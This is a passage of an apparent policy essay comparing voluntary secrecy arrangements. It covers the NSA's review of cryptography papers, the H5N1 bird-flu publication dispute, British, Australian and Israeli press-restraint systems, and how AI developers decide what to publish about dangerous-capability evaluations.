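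The third dispute was about money. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, had been sending cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. In August 1980 it told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, that it would not pay for parts of his project, which the NSA wanted to fund itself. Adleman said he would not take the NSA's money in the current climate, and wondered what would happen if the agency tried to classify his work and he refused. The White House eventually decided that both agencies would fund cryptography. Adleman got his NSF grant that December, on condition that he give the foundation up to sixty days to review any potentially classifiable results before he published them.

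By then both sides had reasons to prefer a voluntary arrangement. Inman wanted legal powers like those the government had over atomic research, but Congress had not granted them. The Justice Department had advised in 1978 that it was unconstitutional to use the arms-export rules to stop private researchers from publishing on cryptography. The researchers knew that Inman might ask Congress for a new law if they offered him nothing.

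### The Study Group's scheme

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 at Inman's request. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They did not seek or receive security clearances. The group first considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because the members could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

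Early in 1981 the group approved a voluntary trial instead. As Wallerstein describes it, authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, deletions or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five. The NSA's director would choose two members and the president's science adviser the other three. Neither authors nor journals had to take part, and those who did could ignore the advice.

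Landau adds that the panel's members would hold top security clearances, and that their conclusions did not bind the NSA either. Since an author could publish anyway, the panel was probably useful mainly because the NSA would have to defend its objections to people who could see the secret reasons for them.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He thought it was too hard to separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the government would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. According to Landau, Davida thought the agency should protect its position by doing better work than its rivals, not by limiting public research.

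The professional societies were lukewarm about the NSA's requests. The American Mathematical Society agreed to publicise them but did not endorse them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the leading society of computer scientists, encouraged authors to submit their papers to the agency but did not ask whether they had. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had less to change because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment.

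### How often did the NSA object?

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, according to Wallerstein. It thought two had implications for national security, and it resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Landau, writing at about the same time, counted 35 papers, with "minor changes" to two. The total had reached about 200 by 1984, according to *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data*, a 1987 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The NSA had challenged nine of these. Authors modified six and withdrew three.

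Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, argued that the scheme had failed because the researchers it was meant for had largely ignored it. That is hard to reconcile with the scheme's 200 submissions, since Wallerstein put the field's whole output at fewer than 100 papers a year. Pierce relied on a book from 1982, when the scheme had barely started.

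His doubts about whether the scheme was voluntary are more persuasive. The NSA had threatened to enforce restrictive laws if researchers did not cooperate, and he thought it would most likely use the arms-export rules. In August 1982 three government departments forced more than 100 unclassified papers out of an optical engineering conference in San Diego by threatening to enforce those rules. The Justice Department might have doubted that this was constitutional, but a cryptographer deciding whether to send a paper to the NSA could not count on winning in court.

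The trial never formally ended. ACM (1994) reported that it was still running fourteen years later and that the NSA had made few requests. Some authors had agreed not to publish, but researchers did not feel imposed upon, and there had been "no long-term chilling effects." In one case the NSA had apparently helped researchers get a secrecy order lifted. Landau, the report's lead author, had thought in the early 1980s that it was too soon to tell whether review would discourage research. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reached the same conclusion as the ACM report but cited it, so it is not independent confirmation.

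There is fairly good evidence that review did little harm, but much less that it did any good. Nobody outside the NSA knows what was in the three withdrawn papers or whether a foreign government would have learned anything from them. The agency may also have let some sensitive papers through on purpose, since an author who receives an objection learns that the result matters. This can create an attention hazard if the author ignores the advice or talks about it.

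The NSA was not entirely satisfied. It most feared a "blockbuster", a paper announcing a radical breakthrough that would get through review and do serious damage, and it expected the danger to grow as more researchers entered the field. It also disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals, presumably because referees would already have copies by the time it objected. The fear of a blockbuster was reasonable, since public-key cryptography had appeared in print in 1976, before the scheme existed, and a single paper that important could matter more to the NSA than the other 199.

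### The Merkle paper

In 1989 an outsider published a paper by Ralph Merkle that his employer, Xerox, had decided to hold back. Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. He had designed two ciphers and a related function for checking that data had not been altered, all meant to run quickly without special hardware. With Xerox's permission, he sent a draft to a few colleagues for comment.

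Markoff (1989), in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, reported that Xerox also showed the paper to the government because it wanted a licence to export a computer program. The NSA therefore seems to have received the paper through compulsory export licensing, not the voluntary scheme. Xerox then decided not to publish it.

A reviewer who was worried about the restriction gave a copy of the draft to John Gilmore, an independent computer consultant. On July 13 Gilmore posted it on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that carried it to more than 8,000 sites around the world. In Gilmore (1989), *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, he also offered to sell printed copies for $10, because the export rules exempted published information that anyone could buy. He could not face criminal charges, and Xerox chose not to sue him.

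It is still unclear how far the NSA was responsible for holding the paper back. Gilmore wrote that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from Xerox. Merkle replied the same day that the agency had never suggested this. He said he fully supported Xerox's decision to defer publication and asked people not to distribute the draft further. Xerox executives told Markoff that the NSA had reviewed the paper and preferred that it not appear, but the company's head of research insisted that this was a business decision and that the NSA had not pressured Xerox. The NSA said it had no record of reviewing the paper.

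Merkle and Xerox could both be right if the agency only stated a preference and Xerox went along with it, as a company that sells to the government might do without being threatened. In that case, the decision would have depended on Xerox's business interests as well as on how dangerous the paper was, and outsiders could not tell which mattered more.

There is no sign that the posting harmed national security. One reader of the discussion group liked the paper but saw nothing really new in it, and could not understand why the NSA would want it kept secret. Dennis Ritchie, a creator of the Unix operating system, was more concerned about the harm to Merkle, whose unfinished work Gilmore had published without permission. The draft had been circulating for months, so restraint depended on everyone who had a copy agreeing to keep it private, and one of them disagreed. The voluntary scheme continued,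 and an NSA spokeswoman told Markoff that the agency approved about 93 per cent of the papers it received.

### The journal editors' statement of 2003

Biologists first relied on journals, rather than a government agency, to review papers. In late 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, and in 2002 researchers announced they had built poliovirus from scratch. Some politicians and security experts asked why journals were publishing such work. In January 2003 a group of editors and scientists met in Washington, and the following month *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals published a joint statement.

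The editors agreed that a paper's potential harm might occasionally outweigh its benefit to society, and that the journal should then ask for changes or decline to publish. They also insisted that papers contain enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work, but they did not explain how an editor could meet both demands when the method was the dangerous part.

The statement left each editor to decide what was dangerous. It did not set up a common panel of reviewers, and an author turned down by one journal could try another. Most editors also had no access to intelligence about who might misuse a paper. In 2004 the US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), made up of outside scientists and security experts who could advise on such questions. The following year the board did not object to two papers on the virus that caused the 1918 influenza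 pandemic.

### The bird-flu papers

The board's hardest case came in 2011. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had submitted its paper to *Nature*.

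The board examined the manuscripts that autumn and unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government relayed this request in December but had no power to enforce it. Some of the information was already public, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September. Anyone who followed the news now knew that the feat was possible, which is what Bostrom called an idea hazard.

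The journals were willing to consider the request, but laboratories that monitor bird flu wanted the missing details so they would know which changes to look for in wild viruses, and other researchers wanted them for testing vaccines and drugs. The editor of *Science* said the journal's response would depend on the government finding a way to give the information to responsible scientists who needed it.

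No system existed for sharing the details only with approved recipients. Officials would have had to decide who qualified in many countries, including some with poor relations with the United States. They would also have needed a way to stop recipients from passing the details on, and to work out how export controls and freedom-of-information law applied. Even a strict list would probably have included hundreds of people. (A developer that wanted to share an AI model's biological test results only with trusted experts would face much the same problem.) In February 2012 a small group convened by the World Health Organization, many of them influenza researchers, concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

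The NSABB met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, to consider revised versions of the two papers. It voted 18 to 0 in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. The majority no longer thought the papers would immediately help someone do harm, and members had heard new evidence that the findings could improve surveillance. Fouchier had also made clear that his virus was less deadly in laboratory animals than early news reports had suggested.

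The board had some new information by March, but its options had also changed. In the autumn it had assumed that scientists who needed the details would get them privately. Now, in practice, the details could go either to everyone or to almost no one. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result it reached. The board still urged the government to develop a way of sharing sensitive findings selectively.

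*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The review had delayed them for several months, and the dispute during that time made them two of the most famous papers in virology. An adversary who missed the Malta talk would have been much more likely to notice the board's request.

### From publication to funding

US policy has since focused on which experiments to fund. On March 29, 2012, the day the board began its second meeting, the government told its agencies to review the research they funded on fifteen dangerous pathogens and toxins. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review of proposals that might create a potential pandemic pathogen.

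A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days. In the meantime, it told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The replacement was not ready by the September 2025 deadline.

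Few virologists can do without public money, so rules like these are not voluntary. Their advantage is that they apply before there is a result to leak. But reviewers have to guess what an experiment will find, and a mistake can prevent useful research altogether. Adleman objected to this kind of power in 1980, when the NSA took an interest in his grant. Cryptographers seem to have found such power more threatening than having the agency read their finished papers.

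### Why the cryptographers' scheme lasted

Cryptography was a much smaller field than biology. Wallerstein put it at a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, so the NSA could read nearly everything they wrote, and the researchers would soon hear if the agency behaved badly. He warned in 1982 that cryptography was unusual in this respect and that the government would find it far harder to judge papers in other sciences. Biologists publish in thousands of journals, and most editors have never handled a dangerous paper.

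The NSA was also unusually well qualified. It made and broke codes itself, so it could check whether a paper threatened a particular system. But it benefited when other people's encryption was poor, so cryptographers had to trust a reviewer with interests of its own, whereas Breit's committee had used physicists to judge physicists' papers. The NSABB had less of a stake in the outcome, but it had to imagine what unknown people might do with a virus, and its experts split 12 to 6 over one manuscript.

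The material reviewers wanted to remove also mattered. The NSA mostly asked for small changes, and there is no record of anyone urgently needing the deleted passages. The bird-flu details were valuable to people trying to prevent a pandemic, who would have been worse off if the details had been withheld with no way to share them privately.

In both fields, the reviewers usually saw a paper only after other people had. Cryptographers sent drafts to colleagues and journals before the NSA could object, and Fouchier spoke in Malta before the board had read his manuscript. Asking authors to wait for a security review before showing anyone a paper would reduce this problem but would also delay the many papers that turn out to be harmless.

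Neither scheme could bind researchers abroad. Landau pointed out that restricting American cryptographers would not stop anyone elsewhere from working on the same questions. One of the two bird-flu papers came from the Netherlands, where the government decided that Fouchier needed an export licence before he could send his revised manuscript to *Science*, even though the American board had already voted for publication. He called this censorship but applied under protest, and received the licence in late April.

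## Is a voluntary code censorship, and who gets a say in it?

Fouchier had a point when he called the export licence censorship, since the Dutch government could have stopped him from sending his paper to *Science*. The word fits less well for a code that lets an editor hear the official advice and publish anyway. Critics of the D-Notice system still call it censorship, but their main complaint is about who agrees to the secrecy and who is affected by it.

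### The case for the British system

The DSMA Committee points out that editors already leave things out of stories to avoid harming individuals, causing financial loss or offending public taste. Few people would call that censorship. On this view, a standing notice helps editors make a similar judgement, and they still decide what to publish.

The media members' veto also means officials cannot write the notices alone. The system's purpose is fairly narrow. According to the DSMA Committee's *What were the recommendations of the DPBAC and DA-Notice Review?*, the independent review of 2015 called for it to continue preventing "inadvertent disclosure" of information that would compromise operations, endanger the people involved or lead to attacks. "Inadvertent" covers an editor who doesn't realise that a detail is dangerous, but not one who has decided to expose something.

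Alan Rusbridger, whose newspaper had twice avoided the committee, later told Declassified Australia's *Revealed* (2025) that its advice was "better than nothing". The Snowden documents contained agents' names, which he did not want to print, and he wanted help spotting anything similar.

Critics of the system have also used its published minutes. The media scholar Julian Petley, in *The State Journalism is in*, quoted the November 2013 minutes at length because no newspaper seemed to have covered them. They record that the vice-chair, who spoke for the media, thought much of what the *Guardian* had published was embarrassing to the government but not a genuine security concern. A few weeks earlier, a Home Office minister had told Parliament that the same stories had done "huge damage". The vice-chair was no intelligence expert, so his opinion doesn't settle whether the stories harmed security,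 but the committee would be unlikely to have published it if it had simply adopted the government's view.

### The case against it

Critics suspect that editors who meet officials regularly come to see secrecy as officials do. The committee's secretary is even closer to the government. Pearls and Irritations' *Lifting the secrecy around plans to censor journalists* describes notes that Australian officials took at a briefing on the British system, which record that he works in the Ministry of Defence building and has a ministry email address. The notes also describe the system's opponents as "mostly the strongest proponents of media freedom". Such people are unlikely to join the committee, so the consent of its media members is weak evidence of what these opponents would accept.

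Newspapers can't be relied on to defend one another either. Petley found that the *Mail*, the *Sun* and the *Telegraph* attacked the *Guardian* over its Snowden reporting, after two years of complaining about the danger of state control of newspapers.

The committee's distinction between embarrassment and harm is sensible, but some requests involve both. Declassified Australia reports that the committee asked a British news site to remove the name of Lieutenant Colonel Sid Purser, a military adviser supporting the government of Cameroon, which the article calls a dictatorship. Naming an officer may put him at risk, but it also helps readers find out what Britain is doing for an authoritarian government. People outside the committee cannot tell whether officials were more concerned about the officer's safety or the disclosure, which is the pretext problem Crootof described.

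The secretary's letters can also read like orders. In October 2023, after reports that special forces had gone to Cyprus, the secretary wrote to editors that publishing such information "contravenes the DSMA notice code" and advised them not to report claims of such deployments without asking first. Editors were free to ignore this advice, but a busy one might not have realised that. The public learned of the letter only when the journalist Matt Kennard published it in July 2025.

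This sort of language goes back to at least 1980. The journalist Duncan Campbell, who attacked the system that year, had been writing in the *New Statesman* about intelligence services whose existence the government did not publicly admit. Other editors asked the system's secretary, Admiral Bill Ash, whether the notices on intelligence and codes still stood. In February he wrote to all of them that both were "in force", although neither had legal force. Campbell's articles are evidence that a determined journalist could disregard the code, but the other editors' question suggests that many took it more seriously than the word "voluntary" implies.

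The state also has a legal backstop, which is the option of using the law when restraint fails. One effect was the *Guardian*'s fear of an injunction. Petley points out another effect, which is that after the *Guardian* destroyed its hard drives under pressure, David Cameron told Parliament that this amounted to an admission that the files were dangerous. Ministers may later use an editor's cooperation under threat as evidence against the editor.

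Readers have the weakest position. No member of the committee represents them, and the secretary does not weigh the public interest. For most of the system's first fifty years they could not object to it, because it stayed secret until May 1961, when its existence came out in Parliament. An editor may represent readers' interests well enough when the paper wants to run a scoop, but does so much less well when the editor has little to gain from publishing and wants to stay on good terms with the ministry.

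Rusbridger preferred the American approach, which involves no committee. He would tell an agency which documents he had, and a case officer would go through them and ask him to leave out details such as a name on page 7. Sometimes he agreed. In Britain he chose to consult the secretary, who was not an expert in the field and could not discuss the documents as directly. Direct talks suit a large newspaper with lawyers and an office abroad, such as the *Guardian*, which continued publishing the Snowden stories from the United States. A small newsroom might not know whom to call or might be afraid to call.

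### Why Australia's code failed

Australia's system collapsed even though it had nearly all the formal safeguards that the British committee cites in its own defence. In *The D-Notice System and the Question of Trust*, Brand traces the Australian system to the late 1940s, when signals intelligence confirmed that Soviet spies were at work in Australia. Britain and the United States worried about the secrets they shared with Australia and pressed it to control its newspapers. Ben Chifley's Labor government resisted, but his conservative successor, Robert Menzies, got eighteen media organisations to agree in principle within a year, and the system began in 1952.

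The committee had to agree to each notice, and a secretary acted as an independent broker. Press members outnumbered officials by design. When the committee last met, in 1982, it had sixteen press members and four from Defence, according to the National Archives of Australia's *D Notices*.

But the government classified both the notices and the existence of the system. Only senior executives received the notices, not reporters or their editors. The notices covered Britain's nuclear tests in Australia, among other subjects, so people living there did not know that the system applied to reporting on the tests.

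In July 1967 Richard Farmer revealed the system in *Nation*, a magazine that had no part in it. The big daily papers kept the system secret and did not follow up his story. Then rumours spread that the committee had stopped an article in the *Australian*, and the prime minister, Harold Holt, had to confirm that the committee existed. He refused to give details, saying that doing so was not in the national interest.

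More breaches followed, including one in 1973, when the *National Times* described the work of Australia's signals intelligence agency although its publisher belonged to the scheme. The American magazine *Ramparts* had revealed the agency a year earlier, so foreign governments could already read about it and the notice mostly hid it from Australians.

A review that year cut the notices from seven to four, declassified them and sent them to more newsrooms. In 1975 the Defence Department reported that most of the media cooperated when officials could show convincingly that security was at stake. The department was judging its own reforms, but it is plausible that openness had repaired some of the damage.

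In 1979 the government proposed fines or prison for publishing information about ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, or its staff. A writer in the *Sydney Morning Herald* warned that the proposal could endanger voluntary restraint. Leaks continued over the next few years. In 1983 an inquiry into a Labor figure's dealings with a Soviet diplomat at first withheld key documents even from the man's lawyer. After the lawyer saw them, the journalist Michelle Grattan judged that they posed "no great danger to our national security".

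By 1994 most news editors claimed not to know about the system or what its notices covered. Brand thinks this happened because journalists came to believe that officials were using security to hide embarrassment, and officials that newspapers were putting their own interests first. She rejects the usual explanation that the system simply fell into disuse. Her account is persuasive, although the last twelve years of neglect must also have contributed.

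Several attempts to revive the system have failed. An inquiry recommended reviving it in 1995, and a later effort by John Howard's government had stalled by 2000. In June 2019 federal police raided the national broadcaster and a journalist's home. Two weeks later Mike Pezzullo, head of the Department of Home Affairs, was texting an adviser to the prime minister about a new version. According to Declassified Australia, he suggested a parliamentary inquiry that would "give us cover to stitch together a deal". This was a poor way to start planning a system that depends on trust.

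Officials nevertheless consulted the British committee over the next three years. Peter Greste, one of the two academics who visited it in 2024, sees the advice as a protection for journalists. He says a reporter in Australia can break the law just by holding a classified document, and that calling the government to ask about it invites an investigation. The British secretary thought these laws left little room for a voluntary code. Both could be right, because journalists who risk investigation by asking the government have the most to gain from a confidential adviser and also the most reason to distrust one.

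UTS (2025) noted that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, had published new proposals along these lines, including one for a "unique Australian alternative" to the British model.

### Israel's agreement with the censor

Israeli editors also have an agreement with the state, but it softens a law that gives the army sweeping powers over the press. The law dates from 1945, when Britain ruled Palestine. *The State vs The Press*, a history by a *Haaretz* journalist, explains that the military censor may ban anything he thinks would harm defence, public safety or public order. Offenders face up to five years in prison, and the censor can seize a newspaper's printing press. In 1984 he closed the newspaper *Hadashot* for a few days after it revealed an official investigation into the killing of two captured bus hijackers.

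Israel has combined negotiation with compulsion in restricting news since the time of its first prime minister, David Ben-Gurion. He once announced a blackout on news of immigration, which is not usually considered a military secret. JTA's *Ben Gurion Discusses Ban on Immigration News with Israel Editors* reports that most editors were firmly opposed when they went to meet him, but agreed to give the blackout a trial. Meanwhile, the government was ordering the appointment of a military censor to enforce it.

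A 1996 agreement gave the press better terms. The censor promised not to close newspapers, and journalists who broke the rules would face a fine or reprimand instead of prison. A joint committee of army, press and public representatives would hear appeals, and a newspaper could still go to court afterwards.

The benefits of belonging to Israel's editors' agreement are clearest from the case of *Ha-Ir*, a Tel Aviv newspaper that was not a member. In 1988 it wanted to criticise the outgoing head of Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, but the censor rejected several drafts and then banned 32 paragraphs. In the Supreme Court's *Schnitzer v. The Chief Military Censor* (1989), Justice Aharon Barak noted that the censor did not in practice use his compulsory powers against newspapers in the agreement. Because *Ha-Ir* was outside it, the regulations applied in full.

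Once the censor had to defend the ban in court, he dropped his objection to eight paragraphs. The newspaper gave up publishing six others. The court let the newspaper publish the criticism and the news that the Mossad chief was leaving. It held that a ban requires a "near certainty" of grave harm to security, and that public criticism contributes to security because it is one check on those in charge.

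The best defence of the arrangement is that it keeps harsh powers largely out of use. *The Israeli paradox* (2011) argues that censorship based on agreement is not necessarily the enemy of the public's right to know. Guy Lurie of the Israel Democracy Institute told The Intercept (2023) that the law is "really draconian" but that informal arrangements soften it. This leaves a lot to the character of the person in charge. In 2015 the departing chief censor, Sima Vaknin-Gil, remarked on the "crazy power" of the job and asked what would happen if she ran wild with it, in an interview published as Baz (2015), *לצנזור יש כוח מטורף ביד. מה יקרה אם מחר אחליט להתפרע?*

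Recent figures, which the censor released at the request of the news site +972 and a freedom-of-information group, suggest how much censorship the agreement still permits. +972 Magazine's *Israeli military censor bans highest number of articles in over a decade* reported that outright bans had already reached a record in 2023. Its *Breaking new records, Israel sees unprecedented spike in media censorship* (2025) covers 2024. The 2025 figures are from an article by +972's Haggai Matar, available in French as Université populaire de Toulouse's *15 articles par jour* (2026).

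| Year | Items banned outright | Items partly redacted | Share of submitted items affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 613 | 2,703 | 31% |
| 2024 | 1,635 | 6,265 | 38% |
| 2025 | 753 | 4,974 | 33% |

Much of the increase reflects the wars that began in October 2023. Newsrooms submitted 20,770 items in 2024, about four times as many as in 2022. But the censor also objected to a larger share of them. The fall in 2025 may not last. During the war with Iran in 2026, the censor told journalists to clear reports on a wide range of subjects, according to CJR's *Israel's Censor Unit Revs Up* (2026). In June the army sent out expanded rules, according to Gann's *Israels Armee verschickt neue Zensurvorgaben an Journalisten* (2026).

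Outsiders cannot tell how many of these interventions protected security, because the censor will not break them down by reason and news outlets are not allowed to tell readers that he has intervened. In November 2023 the chief censor reportedly complained that the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was pressing him to crack down on certain outlets without good reason, which Netanyahu denied. In 2025 the next chief censor reportedly removed stories about Netanyahu's son buying a home abroad. Matar also writes that Channel 14, an ultranationalist broadcaster, repeatedly published sensitive battle plans and was never punished.

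### Is consent under threat voluntary?

Israeli editors face censorship whether or not they sign the agreement, but those who sign get a milder form. Signing is rational, but it is closer to settling a lawsuit than to volunteering. Foreign correspondents have a similar choice, because Israel makes them promise to obey the censor before it gives them a press visa. In 2004 the BBC's Simon Wilson refused to hand over an interview with the nuclear whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu, and Israel barred him from returning until he agreed to follow the rules.

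The D-Notice system is voluntary for British editors, because refusing its advice carries no penalty in itself. It can still work as censorship for readers when an editor defers to officials over something that is merely embarrassing.

It is harder to say whether a code would survive without any threat behind it. As of 2025, +972 knew of no punishment for breaking Israel's rules, yet newsrooms submitted 17,176 items that year. They may submit because they fear the law, in which case the lack of punishments would not show that a code can survive without a threat. But newsrooms also face other pressures. Some Israeli reporters now boast that the censor has cleared their work. Oren Persico, a media critic, told CJR that the public would prefer harsher censorship. Matar blames journalists themselves, not the censor, for how little Israelis saw of the destruction in Gaza.

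Editors and scientists in other countries have kept some secrets without much compulsion. Rusbridger left out some of the material American officials asked him to withhold, and physicists sent their papers to Breit though no law required it. In Australia, a heavier threat seems to have weakened cooperation. Davida feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory powers, and the 1979 proposals suggest that such powers can also drive people away from a voluntary system.

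If the legal threat were removed, publishers would probably still withhold the clearest secrets, such as agents' names and troop movements. They would stop withholding much of the doubtful material, including the kind of criticism that *Ha-Ir* had to go to court to print, but that would be no great loss. Governments will still want a legal backstop because one publisher who refuses can expose a secret that all the others have kept. A more realistic aim than removing it is to make sure it isn't used to punish anyone for asking advice or staying outside the code.

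### Conditions both sides could accept

None of these conditions would require officials to publish a secret or editors to give up the final decision.

1. The code and its general rules should be public. Australia's secrecy left most editors unaware of the rules by 1994, while Britain has published its standing notices without revealing the details they protect.
2. The people bound by the code should be able to veto its rules and refuse its advice without a special penalty. Britain allows both. *Ha-Ir*'s treatment shows what happens when staying outside an agreement exposes a newspaper to harsher powers.
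3. Officials should have to explain the likely harm to someone outside their department. Israel's censor dropped a quarter of his objections to the *Ha-Ir* article once he had to justify them in court. The British secretary already asks departments for reasons, so this would mostly mean holding them to it.
4. Departments should not use what an editor tells the adviser in confidence to seek an injunction or start a prosecution. The *Guardian* stayed away for fear of this, and Greste describes the same fear in Australia. The state could still act on anything it learned in other ways.
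5. Editors should be free to say that they have left something out, at once if that is safe and later if it isn't. Israel forbids this, so its readers cannot question a single decision. A delay would deal with the risk of drawing attention to the secret.
6. Someone should represent the public. On this point Israel's 1996 agreement was ahead of Britain's code, because it gave the public a place on the appeals committee. A public member who only reviewed past advice in confidence would not turn the committee into the arbitrator that the British government feared in 2015.

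## What do AI developers and evaluators hold back today?

AI companies have no shared code that meets those conditions. Each company decides for itself what to withhold, guided by a few industry documents and, more recently, by laws in California and the European Union. Compared with 2019, the leading companies publish far more about the harm their models could do and far less about how they build them.

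### From GPT-2 to models behind a counter

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 and instead released a small version with 117 million parameters. It also withheld the training code and important parts of the dataset. In May it released a version about three times as large and said it would share the two largest, with 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters, with partners working on ways to counter misuse.

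Some observers appreciated the caution. According to Crootof, others accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, or suggested it rename itself "ClosedAI". OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

By then other developers were following OpenAI's lead. The start-up AI21 Labs released a 345-million-parameter model on the grounds that models of that size were already public. By this reasoning, which is much like the public-domain exception, each OpenAI release also loosened the restraint on other developers.

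OpenAI could not have been sure in February 2019 that GPT-2 was harmless, although it looks harmless now, and a nine-month delay was a fairly modest precaution. The machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity made a more lasting criticism, that the field had no consensus on responsible disclosure.

Under staged release, developers expected to give the public the whole model eventually. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer plan to do that with their strongest models. Customers can use these models only through servers that the companies or their partners control, so a company can hold back a single ability or offer it only to some customers. Each company also has to decide how much to publish about its tests of dangerous abilities.

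### Sorting test results by audience

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has published the most detailed guidance on what to report. Its March 2025 brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, sorts the contents of a biological safety test by who should see them.

| Who may see it | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, models tested, sample tasks, main findings and limitations |
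| Trusted researchers, government agencies and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and techniques for getting more out of a model |
| Only those who need it to manage the risk, such as the developer | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets |

The forum's default is for developers to share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so is safe. A public report might include one question from a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) but leave out the name of the virus. A developer could tell more people about a specific vulnerability after fixing it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

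The forum's experts disagreed about whether developers should publish their elicitation techniques, which testers use to draw out a model's full ability. Many favored publication, since a low score means little if the testers barely tried. Others worried that it could help people misuse models. The forum put the techniques in the middle row but suggested that developers might publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation.

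How much a developer should publish can also depend on the result. Some experts favour more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and there is less to hide. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the developer may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is sensible for any single report, but once readers know the rule, they can infer a worrying result from a report with few details.

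The advice on naming models is also hard to follow. The forum recommends naming a model that is already public, so that outside experts can help reduce the risk, but advises against naming a model with an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risks. These recommendations conflict when a public model has such a vulnerability, which is the case that matters most.

The Frontier Model Forum gives both safety and commercial reasons for some of its restrictions. For example, it wants training data to stay private because of misuse, attention hazards and "proprietary concerns". A developer can follow this guidance without saying which reason applies.

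### What a good report would contain

The tiers tell a developer what it may publish, but not what readers need in order to judge a test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for that purpose after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks, and it grades how clearly a developer reported a test, not how good the test was. Among other things, a report should state:

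- which threat the test is relevant to, and what score would rule a dangerous ability in or out
- how many questions there were, and how people or another model graded the answers
- which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards switched on, and how they elicited its abilities
- the average or best score, the uncertainty and the number of runs
- how well humans did, or why a human comparison was not feasible
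- what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed

Most of this withheld information would be of little use to someone building a weapon, but it can change what a score means. OpenAI once rewrote a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols as open-ended questions, which made it harder and more realistic. Outsiders can interpret the new scores only if they know what changed. Some developers have also reported results only for models with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone found a jailbreak.

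When a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave it out, show it to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that party. This seems the most useful idea in the standard, because an outsider can check the redaction and readers don't have to rely on the developer's word alone.

AI companies often report test results that outsiders can't clearly interpret. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the biological tests in model cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. It concluded that benchmarks were the only tests whose reported results outsiders could clearly interpret. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

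### What the companies promise

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy on how they will test for catastrophic risks and respond to them. McCaslin and colleagues quote two developers' commitments on publication. OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations for each category of risk it tracks, and its reasons for deploying a model. Anthropic promised to release "key information" about evaluation and deployment, "not including sensitive details", and this wording lets Anthropic decide which details are sensitive.

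Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. The scores measure what companies promise, not what they do, and some companies have revised their frameworks since. Most of the frameworks used phrases like "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%, so unrealistic criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

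Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports covering all its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section of the February 2026 report on automated AI research. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report contained no redactions on which Anthropic had asked it to comment. However, Anthropic omitted much of the evidence for the report's conclusions, which relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR had seen some of this evidence but did not review whether Anthropic was right to omit it.

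Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had redactions, including one about an incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of these reports but has not done so.

### One test in one system card

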